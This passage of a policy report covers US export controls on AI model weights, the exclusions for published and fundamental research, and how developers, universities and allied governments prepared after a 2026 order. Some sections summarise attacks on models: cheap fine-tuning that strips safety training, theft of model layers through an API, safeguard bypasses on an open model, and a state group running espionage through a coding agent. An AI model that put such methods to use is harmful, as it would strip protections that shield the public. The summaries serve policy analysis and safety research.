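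The developer should also prepare to dispute the danger that officials cite. Anthropic responded to the June order by proposing a scale for rating flaws in safeguards, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale rates a bypass by how much new ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's tests, the flaw Amazon found would score low for new ability, since weaker models could do the same things. A developer with such a score ready could give officials stronger evidence than a verbal assurance, though officials could still ignore it.

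### What firms have done since June 2026

The clearest documented change is in what Anthropic tells investors. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, describes a prospectus that lists a repeat of the June order as a risk. According to Zhou, the version Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 adds that a future restriction could last longer or cover more models, and that some employees may need authorization to see technology or source code even inside the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Flags Visa Risks Tied to Its AI Policy Advocacy* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that the government might respond to its political positions with immigration measures against its staff, but the filing describes no actual case. Companies list many remote risks in such filings to protect themselves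 from lawsuits, so these warnings don't show how likely Anthropic thinks a new order is.

Besides the early access it promised the government in June, Anthropic has committed technical staff to work beside government testers and said it would share threat reports with officials before publishing them. It also announced a round-the-clock team to watch for reports of serious bypasses and a program for outside researchers to submit them. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6 is the only launch delay clearly linked to this episode.

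There is much less evidence of changes to contracts and hosting. The suspension clauses predate the order, and no major developer appears to have announced that it moved weights to another country because of it. Anthropic warned in its filing that customers might delay purchases or demand more contractual protection, but Nolan reports that this warning was about the dispute with the Pentagon. Some competitors changed their advertising. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Japanese company Sakana promoted a model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

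Law firms' warnings go well beyond this record. Mayer Brown wrote in June that any company selling AI through the cloud could face similar treatment, especially if its tools find software flaws, and that foreign employees who merely maintain AI systems might need licenses. Both warnings assumed a broad reading of the letter. The firm also offered a narrower reading, in which BIS was concerned only with the models' offensive abilities. By early December, BIS had not publicly adopted the broad reading.

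An earlier forecast shows why a developer should be careful with such advice. In January 2025, Gibson Dunn advised developers to start planning for the AI Diffusion Rule at once, expecting enough of it to survive the change of administration. BIS abandoned the rule less than four months later. A client that had rebuilt its data centers to comply would have wasted much of the money, but one that had only listed its weights and who could access them would have had a useful record when the June order came.

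## Publishing weights and working with researchers abroad

A developer that publishes its weights can skip much of this preparation, because published software and technology are outside the EAR. University researchers depend on the same exclusion and on a second one for fundamental research. BIS wrote both for information that people intend to share with everyone, so the exclusions are of little use for weights that a laboratory keeps private.

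### What the two exclusions cover

The exclusion for published information is in *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. It applies to anything the public can get and pass on freely, whether from a website, an open library or a public conference. Whether weights count as software or technology makes no difference to this exclusion.

The exclusion also covers some material before it is public. An author can send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers, conference organizers or researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends to make it public once accepted.

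An item does not qualify for this exclusion if recipients are restricted from passing it along. A license that lets people download weights but forbids them to share copies would probably not qualify, while one that only bans certain uses probably would. In February 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it approved, which would not have counted as publishing. Someone leaked them online about a week later. Section 734.7 does not specify who has to make an item public, so it is unclear whether leaked weights qualify.

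The government applied the test literally in an example in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), about a graduate who wanted to send a colleague overseas a doctoral thesis on a controlled technology. The graduate could send it freely if the university library kept it on open shelves and listed it in the catalog. If the library did not make it readily available, the graduate had to rely on the exclusion for fundamental research or check whether a license was needed.

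That exclusion is in § 734.8, BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely, and which the researchers have not agreed to keep secret for commercial or national security reasons. The results are outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, this holds even if no journal accepts the paper.

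A sponsor may check a draft for its own confidential information or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, but the researchers lose the exclusion if the sponsor can veto publication. LBNL, a national laboratory in Berkeley, California, warns its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on the research team's citizenship. The exclusion applies again once all restrictions on publication have ended.

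A laboratory can also bring its software or technology under the EAR by deciding to keep it proprietary. COGR (2025), an association of research universities, notes that this often happens when open research turns into commercial development.

The most important condition for AI is that Section 734.8 covers what researchers produce but not controlled software or technology that someone gives them to work with. A scientist who studies a company's closed model can therefore publish the findings freely, but that does not give the scientist a right to receive the weights.

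The November 2026 rule amended the part of the regulations that contains both exclusions, but the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions no change to either in its summary.

### Four cases

The table is based on the assumption that weights are either software or technology. The last column covers the case where BIS has sent the developer a letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

| Act | Does an exclusion apply? | License needed in December 2026? | License needed under such a letter? |
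|---|---|---|---|
| Posting weights for anyone to download | Yes | No | Probably not, but nobody has tested this |
| Sending unreleased weights to a university in Zurich | Only if the laboratory intends to publish them | No | Yes, unless it intends to publish them |
| Giving a closed model's weights to an Indian doctoral student in the US | No | No | Yes, if weights are technology |
| Publishing a paper that describes a model without its weights | Yes, for the paper | No | No |

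A developer that posts weights on a public website does not have to ask BIS first. The law is less clear if BIS has already sent the developer a letter requiring a license. The developer could argue that the weights stop being subject to the EAR as soon as they become public. It could also point to BIS's separate provision treating the posting of some encryption software as an export, which would be unnecessary if all posting already counted. But if a court disagreed, the developer would have knowingly violated an order by exporting the weights to the whole world.

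Harvard Law Review suggests that § 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" in June. This seems doubtful because Anthropic had made Fable 5's answers widely available but had not published the model itself.

Publishing weights also does not allow a developer to help everyone who downloads them. If an engineer in Seattle knowingly helps Russian military intelligence fine-tune an open model, the control on Americans' services still applies.

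The laboratory sending weights to Zurich can treat an advance copy for its Swiss co-authors as published if it plans to release the weights with a joint paper. If it plans to publish only the findings, the copy is an ordinary export, which currently requires no license for Zurich because the weights are EAR99. Sending the same weights to the Harbin Institute of Technology would require a license because the institute is on BIS's Entity List of foreign organizations that need one to receive US items.

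The doctoral student's position depends on where the model came from. If a company lends its closed model to an American university under a secrecy agreement, the student can analyze the results and put them in a thesis, but the model is an input and stays under the EAR. If a letter then required a license for the weights, the student could lose access halfway through a degree. A cautious university might promise the company to keep foreign students off the project. That promise could make the university lose the exclusion for the project's results, and it would then have to check those too.

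The paper is the easiest case. Its authors can send drafts to reviewers in any of the usual countries and present it at an open conference. They have to be more careful with what they leave out of it. If a colleague in Singapore asks for a training method they have decided to keep secret and they explain it by email, they are exporting unpublished technology.

Under these rules, weights that a laboratory withholds because it considers them dangerous remain subject to the EAR, even though publishing them would remove them from its scope.

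### Whether a government could restrict publication

BIS already controls two kinds of published files. Some published encryption software stays under the EAR unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. Since 2020, the EAR has also covered a file for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if someone posts it online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

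The firearm rule is the closer precedent for weights because it also covers a file that a machine can use directly and that few people would read. To copy it, BIS would have to require a license for certain weights and add a paragraph to § 734.7 stating that they remain controlled after publication. BIS could do this quickly, without the usual notice and comment. But a general AI model has many harmless uses, whereas a firearm file has one purpose, and a publisher of weights would have a stronger free speech claim than a company selling API access.

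The restriction would also have to come before the release. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so export controls can work only at certain chokepoints. One possible chokepoint is the few websites that host most open models. Their operators could refuse to host a restricted file, but people who already had a copy could share it by other means. According to an article in Just Security, any attempt to keep public models from particular foreigners would be "porous and ineffective".

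### From the NTIA report to the position in 2026

The US government considered these restrictions in 2024 and decided against them for the time being. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out doing so later. NTIA's *Recommendations* proposed that the government collect evidence about specific risks, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if the evidence crossed one.

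NTIA wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. A restriction can do the most good during this period. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models were 5 to 22 months behind closed ones, depending on the task, and the gap has since narrowed. NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

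The report left open which law would support a restriction. It mentioned the Export Administration Act as a possibility, although Congress had replaced that act with ECRA in 2018.

The present administration has gone back and forth. In July 2026 it seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). An essay in Tech Policy Press recounts that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies replied with an open letter against "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick the following week, according to Mitchell.

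The pre-release review framework that officials presented on August 4 exempts open-weight models. But an open model could face review later if it made a breakthrough in capability, according to people familiar with the framework cited in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Two weeks after the presentation, the White House published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the list does not include open-weight AI.

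In practice this is close to NTIA's advice to leave open weights alone and keep the option of restricting them. The main difference is that NTIA wanted criteria for deciding which models to test before release and wanted as many of the results published as possible, while the current framework is secret. A university that builds a five-year project on open models cannot tell what would end the exemption. The industry does not seem to regard the matter as settled. In December the Business Software Alliance was still asking lawmakers to protect access to open models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

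The Entity List restricts what people send to an organization, so adding a Chinese laboratory to it would not by itself stop Americans from downloading the laboratory's models. It would make joint work harder, because an American would probably need a license to share unpublished code with the laboratory. Chinese export restrictions could also reduce the supply of Chinese models. Uren reports that Beijing was considering restrictions that would include open weights.

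### What safety research needs from weights

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior by examining the numbers it computes while producing an answer, and by changing some of them to see the effect. An ordinary API is of little use for this because it returns only the answer. An organization hosting the model can instead run the researcher's experiment on its own servers and send back the measurements. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a research service based at Northeastern University in Boston, does this with open-weight models.

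Developers of closed models could offer something similar, but they have reason to worry about leaks. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) recovered one complete layer from each of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only the numerical scores the API returned with its answers.

Fine-tuning tests measure how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards. Toh and Jain (2026) collect several results in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. One team removed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B using less than $200 of computing, and another needed only about a hundred training examples for a similar attack. A third removed the protections of a closed model through its developer's own fine-tuning API, so some of this research can be done remotely. But the developer decides which methods the API allows and can cut off an experiment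 that looks like an attack, while someone who holds the weights can try any method.

Changes that ordinary customers make to a model also need testing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, and standard evaluations often missed the change.

Remote access works best for independent evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had the US government, a British government institute and private organizations help its own teams test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and together they spent thousands of hours on it. Evaluators also need a version without safeguards to find out what a model could do if misused, and only the developer can provide one. However, other scientists can repeat work done through remote access only while the developer keeps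 the same version running, whereas published weights do not change.

Toh and Jain propose a compromise in which anyone could download less capable models, while vetted auditors and researchers would get supervised access to the most capable ones. Much evaluation and perhaps some interpretability work could then continue, but outsiders would still need permission, which a developer or regulator could withdraw.

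Researchers abroad would face another legal problem. In its cloud opinions, BIS treated remote use as a service because it transferred no technology. A scientist in Toronto who receives detailed measurements of a model's internal workings gets something much closer to technology than a customer who has the model summarize a contract. The remote access most useful for safety research is therefore also the kind BIS could most easily call an export.

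### Evidence of effects on collaboration

The June 2026 order cut off every Fable 5 user, including academics who were testing the model. AI Village, a community of security researchers, helped draft the open letter of June 14. AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* accepted that governments may regulate their companies but asked for a more transparent process. No research group appears to have publicly reported canceling a project or moving one abroad because of the order.

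The day after the order, the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and marketed it as free of borders, according to an article in Lawfare. This gave researchers another choice if they wanted a model that nobody could switch off. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the timing shows good marketing rather than a shift in research. An article in Just Security predicts that most universities will build on open models because they will never be able to afford to train frontier models. The prediction is plausible, but it does not depend on export controls.

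Better data exist on the China Initiative, a US Justice Department program that investigated researchers' ties to China from 2018 to 2022. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (2023), Philippe Aghion and colleagues used publication records to compare Chinese scientists who had previously written papers with Americans and similar scientists who had not. After the program began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell relative to the second group's. The effect was stronger for the most productive scientists and in fields that Americans dominated.

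For *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. About 65 percent were worried about collaborating with China, and 86 percent thought recruiting top international students was harder than it had been five years earlier. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and the pandemic had also disrupted recruitment.

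Both studies measured responses to criminal investigations, which probably frighten people more than a license requirement does. The studies are still relevant to weights because breaking an export order can also be a crime, and because they suggest that researchers may avoid lawful work when they are unsure what the law allows.

Research on the deemed export rule itself is scarce, and no study appears to have measured how a control on weights affects joint papers or hiring. The June order is unlikely to provide that evidence. It ended within weeks, and papers usually take months to write and publish, so any effect would be very hard to find in publication records. A control that lasted a year would be easier to study, because researchers could compare groups that had relied on the restricted model with groups that had always used open models.

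## How allied governments prepare for US decisions

In June 2026, foreign researchers lost access to Fable 5, as did government agencies, hospitals and banks in countries allied with the United States. An allied government can do little about a license application, which is normally between the developer and BIS. But it can estimate which of its users would keep access to American models, how much notice they would get, and what it could offer Washington for better terms.

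In June, all foreign users lost access without notice. Allies can start planning from the rough estimate that any one leading developer has a 10 percent chance of facing an order each year. A country that relies on one developer therefore has a 10 percent annual chance of being affected. If its agencies and firms use all five, the chance that the US government restricts at least one of them in a year is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 41 percent, but the chance that it restricts all five is only one in 100,000.

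These figures assume that each order is independent, which is doubtful because the same officials decide about all five companies, and they asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 within two weeks of the order against Anthropic. Buying from several American suppliers therefore protects a country against an order aimed at one company, but not against a general change in US policy.

### From the 2025 tiers to the June order

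In the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, BIS put ten of the European Union's 27 member states in its favored group and left out the rest, including Poland and Portugal. On the day BIS announced the rule, European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said in a joint statement that they were concerned about the limits on some member states' access to advanced chips, and that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk.

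Shortly before the announcement, Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank, predicted that the EU would complain and might use its untested law against economic coercion. The EU did complain, but BIS abandoned the rule before the dispute went further. Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea were in the favored group and had much less reason to object.

That status did not help them in June 2026. The British prime minister's office was lobbying for an exemption by June 15, according to *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026). *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported that White House officials signaled there was "zero chance" of one. The EU was also seeking an exemption, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity*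 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts French President Emmanuel Macron's warning that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

Official reactions from Canada, Japan and South Korea are harder to find. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the refusal applies to every G7 country, which would include Canada and Japan. South Korea, which is not in the G7, was in a more awkward position because American officials already suspected one of its telecommunications companies of ties to China.

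The order also cut off people whom the United States had reason to help. They included cyber defenders in partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Lutnick's exceptions for Mythos 5, made two weeks later, went to organizations on an American list. In July, a British parliamentary committee used the episode to argue that foreign powers could take away key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

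### British testers lose and regain early access

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body set up in 2023, tests advanced models before release if developers agree. In April 2026 it was the only government organization outside the United States with access to Anthropic's first Mythos model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The June order, as the US government interpreted the law, would have required Anthropic to get a license before letting AISI use Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the institute's testing of that model in July, after Lutnick had lifted the controls.

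Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on September 1 without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

An explanation came on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

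The administration reversed the request in October, according to a Telegraph report summarized in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the two governments had worked closely to preserve the access, but he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", as Stan (2026) reports in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. On December 3, a Foreign Office minister confirmed in a written answer, UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), that AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment".

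The September request was not an export order, so there was no license for Anthropic to apply for or decision for Britain to appeal. Lobbying worked this time, about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Conner had asked, among other things, whether developers could still share models with foreign governments under the pre-release framework, and the outcome settled that question, at least for Britain.

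Britain can offer testing expertise in return. In July, its AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American counterpart, CAISI, jointly assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. Few other allies could have contributed as much. Some are trying to catch up by working with Britain. According to AISI, Britain has a testing agreement with Australia and issued a joint statement on AI security with Germany in June. In April, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as other "middle powers" that Britain would work with, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Such agreements can spread testing methods, but they do not give a partner access to a model that its developer has withheld.

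### Woodward and Rogoyski's six measures

Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey published their paper in August, before the dispute over testing. They argue that access to leading models is becoming part of national cyber defense and that almost no country can secure that access by training its own. The cost of a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020, and a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars. They recommend combining six cheaper measures instead. The table uses their cost figures where they give them.

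| Measure | What it protects against | Cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated access guarantees | Withdrawal without notice | Political concessions | The United States can break its promise |
| Running models on domestic servers | Remote shutdown | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | The chips are still foreign, and updates can stop |
| Open-weight reserves | Loss of every closed model | Free files, but expensive hardware | Weaker at difficult hacking tasks |
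| Pooled regional capability | Costs too high for one country | The EU aims to raise €200 billion | Partners have to agree on who gets priority |
| Skills and testing | Inability to judge or adapt a model | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Trained people can leave |
| Basic cybersecurity | Most attacks, with or without AI | No estimate | Doesn't replace a lost model |

Woodward and Rogoyski want allies to negotiate assurances like those governments already seek for energy and defense supplies. These would include published criteria for restrictions, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if access fails. They also suggest that producer countries keep allied cyber agencies and infrastructure operators connected even when they restrict everyone else.

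An ally needs something to trade for such a guarantee. The Netherlands has ASML, which leads the world in the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. The United Arab Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus. Even a US guarantee may not be enough. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe built its own system, Galileo, because it could not be sure that GPS would stay available in a crisis.

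Running a model domestically gives an ally more control. If a British agency kept a licensed copy of a closed American model on its own servers, it could probably continue using that copy under an order like June's. But it would need a US license to receive a new version or pass its copy to a hospital. Leading developers also rarely hand over closed weights.

Open weights avoid that problem if the country has already downloaded them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the files themselves rather than rely on a hosting service, which another government could close. Governments would also need the hardware to run the models. Moonshot, for example, recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

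In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 was useful but clearly weaker than the best closed models. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, it never managed to run its own code on the target, while the most capable closed models did so about 20 times. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same results. Sorting security logs or deciding which flaws to patch takes much less ability, so an open model may be good enough.

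For important services, Woodward and Rogoyski recommend two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, plus an open-weight fallback. In practice, the countries that produce these models are the United States and China, and many defense ministries and power companies could not accept a Chinese supplier. Their second closed model would also be American and might be subject to the same change in policy, so the open-weight fallback matters more to them than the second supplier.

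Pooling would let small countries afford more computing power. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each, but it will have to import the chips. Even Britain, one of the better-equipped countries, is far behind on its own. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a cluster for training a leading model uses 25 to 35 times as much. The £750 million machine the government plans for 2030 is enough to run and test capable models, but not to compete with leading laboratories.

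The case for skills and basic security is stronger because both would help even if the United States never restricted another model. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford figures showing that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017. Allies may now find it easier to keep their own researchers and developers. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that AI-run attacks have so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. They think a pound spent fixing these almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent training a model.

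Their argument relies heavily on one order that lasted 18 days. They acknowledge that the order might be an aberration, but reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. The White House request in September supports this claim, although it affected testers rather than ordinary users and did not rely on the same power.

A government with little money could reasonably start with security and skills, then store one or two open models and pay for enough hardware to run them. It should also ask for access guarantees, but not cut the budget for this fallback if it gets them.

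### Allies' own export controls

None of the four allied export control systems below appears to list model weights. All four cover software and technology sent electronically, so a government that wanted to control weights would only need to add an entry to its existing control list.

| Jurisdiction | Main law | Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner at home | Controls on unlisted items |
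|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2021/821 | Generally not an export | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses |
| United Kingdom | Export Control Act 2002 and Export Control Order 2008 | Not an export, with limited rules for weapons of mass destruction | Similar to the EU's |
| Japan | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act | Can need a license | Weapons and military uses |
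| South Korea | Foreign Trade Act | Can need a license | Weapons and military uses |

The EU regulation counts making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU as an export. This would cover both a download link and an uploaded file, but it applies poorly to API customers, for the same reason as in US law. Member states issue the licenses, and each can also control items that are not on the EU list for reasons of public security or human rights, as the Netherlands did in 2023 for chipmaking machines. Once one member state has listed an item this way, another can require a license for it based on that listing.

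Britain can add items to its own export control list by ministerial order, as it did in 2024 for quantum computers and some semiconductor technology. Outside export law, ministers can use the National Security and Investment Act 2021 to review and block the purchase or licensing of sensitive assets, including software and algorithms. In 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They could probably use the same power if a British laboratory tried to sell its weights.

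Japan's rules are closer to the American deemed export rule. Since 2022, a company in Japan may need a license to share controlled technology even with a resident whom a foreign government or organization strongly influences, for example through an employment contract or large payments. South Korean law covers transfers of controlled technology from Koreans to foreigners, including transfers within South Korea.

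These powers would give allies little leverage at present. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index in which the fifty top-ranked models all come from the United States or China. Britain could control weights held by a laboratory in London, but it couldn't use that power to get access to a model kept in California.

### Why there is no common entry

Most of these governments base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree which weapons and dual-use items to control and then license exports separately. Every member must agree to each new entry, including Russia, which has little reason to help the others restrict advanced technology. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced controls on quantum computers and chipmaking equipment without waiting for consensus. In September 2024 BIS created a license exception for countries with equivalent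 controls on these items.

Wassenaar members would struggle to agree on controls for model weights even without Russia. They would have to settle whether weights are software or technology and how to measure whether a model is dangerous. They would also have to decide what to do about open models, since the lists generally exclude published software and technology. The United States offered answers to all three questions in 2025 but has since deleted them. China, which makes the most capable open-weight models, is not a member, so the agreement would not cover those models.

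A smaller group of countries could still adopt the same control, as some did for quantum computers. Its members would have to trust one another's licensing, and the June order suggests that the United States was not ready to trust even that of its closest allies.

### China's controls

China restricts exports of AI technology through a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries maintain. In 2020 they added several AI technologies, including interactive AI interfaces and personalized recommendation based on data analysis. The catalogue does not name model weights, but its wording is broad enough to cover some of the technology behind them. A company exporting a restricted technology needs approval before it starts substantive negotiations and then a license for the signed contract.

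China's separate Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use and military items. It also applies when a Chinese company or citizen provides a controlled item to a foreign person or organization. The government can impose temporary controls on unlisted items for up to two years under the law, a little like BIS's 0Y521 class.

A multinational with a laboratory in Shanghai could need permission from both the United States and China. Suppose its American staff send a closed model to Shanghai, where a Chinese team improves it and sends it back. Sending the model to Shanghai currently requires no US license if the recipient is an ordinary civilian user, but it would if the recipient were on the Entity List or worked for military intelligence. Sending it back might require a Chinese license if the improvement used a restricted technology. If the United States then banned the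 Shanghai team from using the model, cutting off the team's access could create a legal problem in China, because the country's commerce ministry can forbid companies to comply with certain foreign laws.

A company that moves abroad may still be subject to its original country's export rules. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, complied with Chinese export rules.

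### Moving weights between London and San Francisco

Suppose an American developer has laboratories in San Francisco and London and keeps its weights private. It trains one model in each city and copies each model to the other laboratory. The table shows the permissions it might need, assuming neither laboratory works for a prohibited user or purpose. A "June-style letter" is a letter from BIS that names the model concerned.

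| Movement | US license in December 2026 | US license under a June-style letter | UK license in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco model to London | No | Yes | No |
| That copy from London to Paris | No | Yes, as a reexport | No |
| That copy to an Indian engineer in London | No | Yes, if weights are technology | No |
| London model to San Francisco | No | Not for its arrival | No |
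| London model from San Francisco back to London | No | Yes | No |

The San Francisco model is of US origin, so under such a letter the British laboratory would need a US license to send its copy to Paris, even though neither British nor EU law required one. The EAR can also treat a release to someone from a third country, such as the Indian engineer, as a reexport to that person's country, a rule with no general equivalent in British law.

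The EAR does not require a license to bring a London developer's model into the United States, but an item in the United States is subject to the EAR wherever it came from. If the developer sent the model to San Francisco for a week of tests, it could then need a US license to send the tested copy home. A copy that never left London might stay outside the EAR if the developer had trained the model without controlled US content. This is much less certain if the developer started from an American model, because BIS has not said how much retraining would give a model a new origin.

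If an engineer in London logs in to a San Francisco server and can copy the weights, the developer should treat that as an export. Whether remote access counts as an export when the engineer can only send the model prompts is still disputed.

A British control on weights would require another license to send the model to San Francisco. Ministers would probably waive this requirement with a general license, as they do for most dual-use exports to the United States. For now, the developer's most useful precaution is to keep a clean copy of the London model in Britain, with a record of where it was trained and what it was built from. If BIS restricted the San Francisco model, the London team would then have a reasonable chance of continuing to work on its own.

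## Judging whether controls on weights achieve their purpose

Developers, universities and allied governments spend time and money on precautions against US controls. Whether the controls are worth this time and money depends on their purpose. Supporters have offered at least four purposes, and a control can serve one without serving another.

| Purpose | Sign of success | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
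| Delaying rival states | A rival gets an ability months later than it otherwise would | Theft, or a good model of its own |
| Keeping dangerous abilities from criminals | Criminals cannot find an equally capable model without safeguards | One comparable open-weight model |
| Buying time for defenders | Defenders fix important flaws before attackers have the model | Rules that also shut out defenders |
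| Gaining bargaining power | Somebody gives something up in return for access | An acceptable substitute |

A control should be judged only by what it changes. Leading closed-weight developers already keep their weights secret for commercial reasons, so a license requirement for weights mainly affects foreign servers, foreign staff and the few customers who would hold a copy. The June order went further because it also covered remote access.

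### The case for control

Once someone has copied a model's weights, the developer cannot take the copy back. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic found in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organizations. The model did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic could see the activity and close the accounts because the model ran on its servers. If the group had had the weights, it could have continued without Anthropic seeing or stopping it.

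Anyone who obtains the weights also avoids the cost of training, which matters most to a rival with less computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

A developer that gives up the weights can no longer enforce its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The testers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but the nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI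 caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

In cybersecurity, a delay of a few months can be valuable because defenders can use it to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building complete attacks, did not appear until August.

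Developers need time to fix a flaw after it is found, and more time to get the fix to users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. If a model this capable had been public in April, attackers would have had it as soon as the defenders did.

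However, the defenders' head start came from Anthropic's decision to limit the release, and an export control could have made that head start less useful. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that Mythos found decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose lead developer works in Canada. Under an order like June's, Anthropic would have needed a license to let that developer use the model to look for more flaws.

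### How far behind open models are

The case for control depends on the assumption that people who are refused a model cannot get a similar one elsewhere. The R Street Institute asks whether restricting one provider controls the capability itself or "only controls who can use it easily".

One way to judge the controls is to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index of benchmarks and finds when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out.

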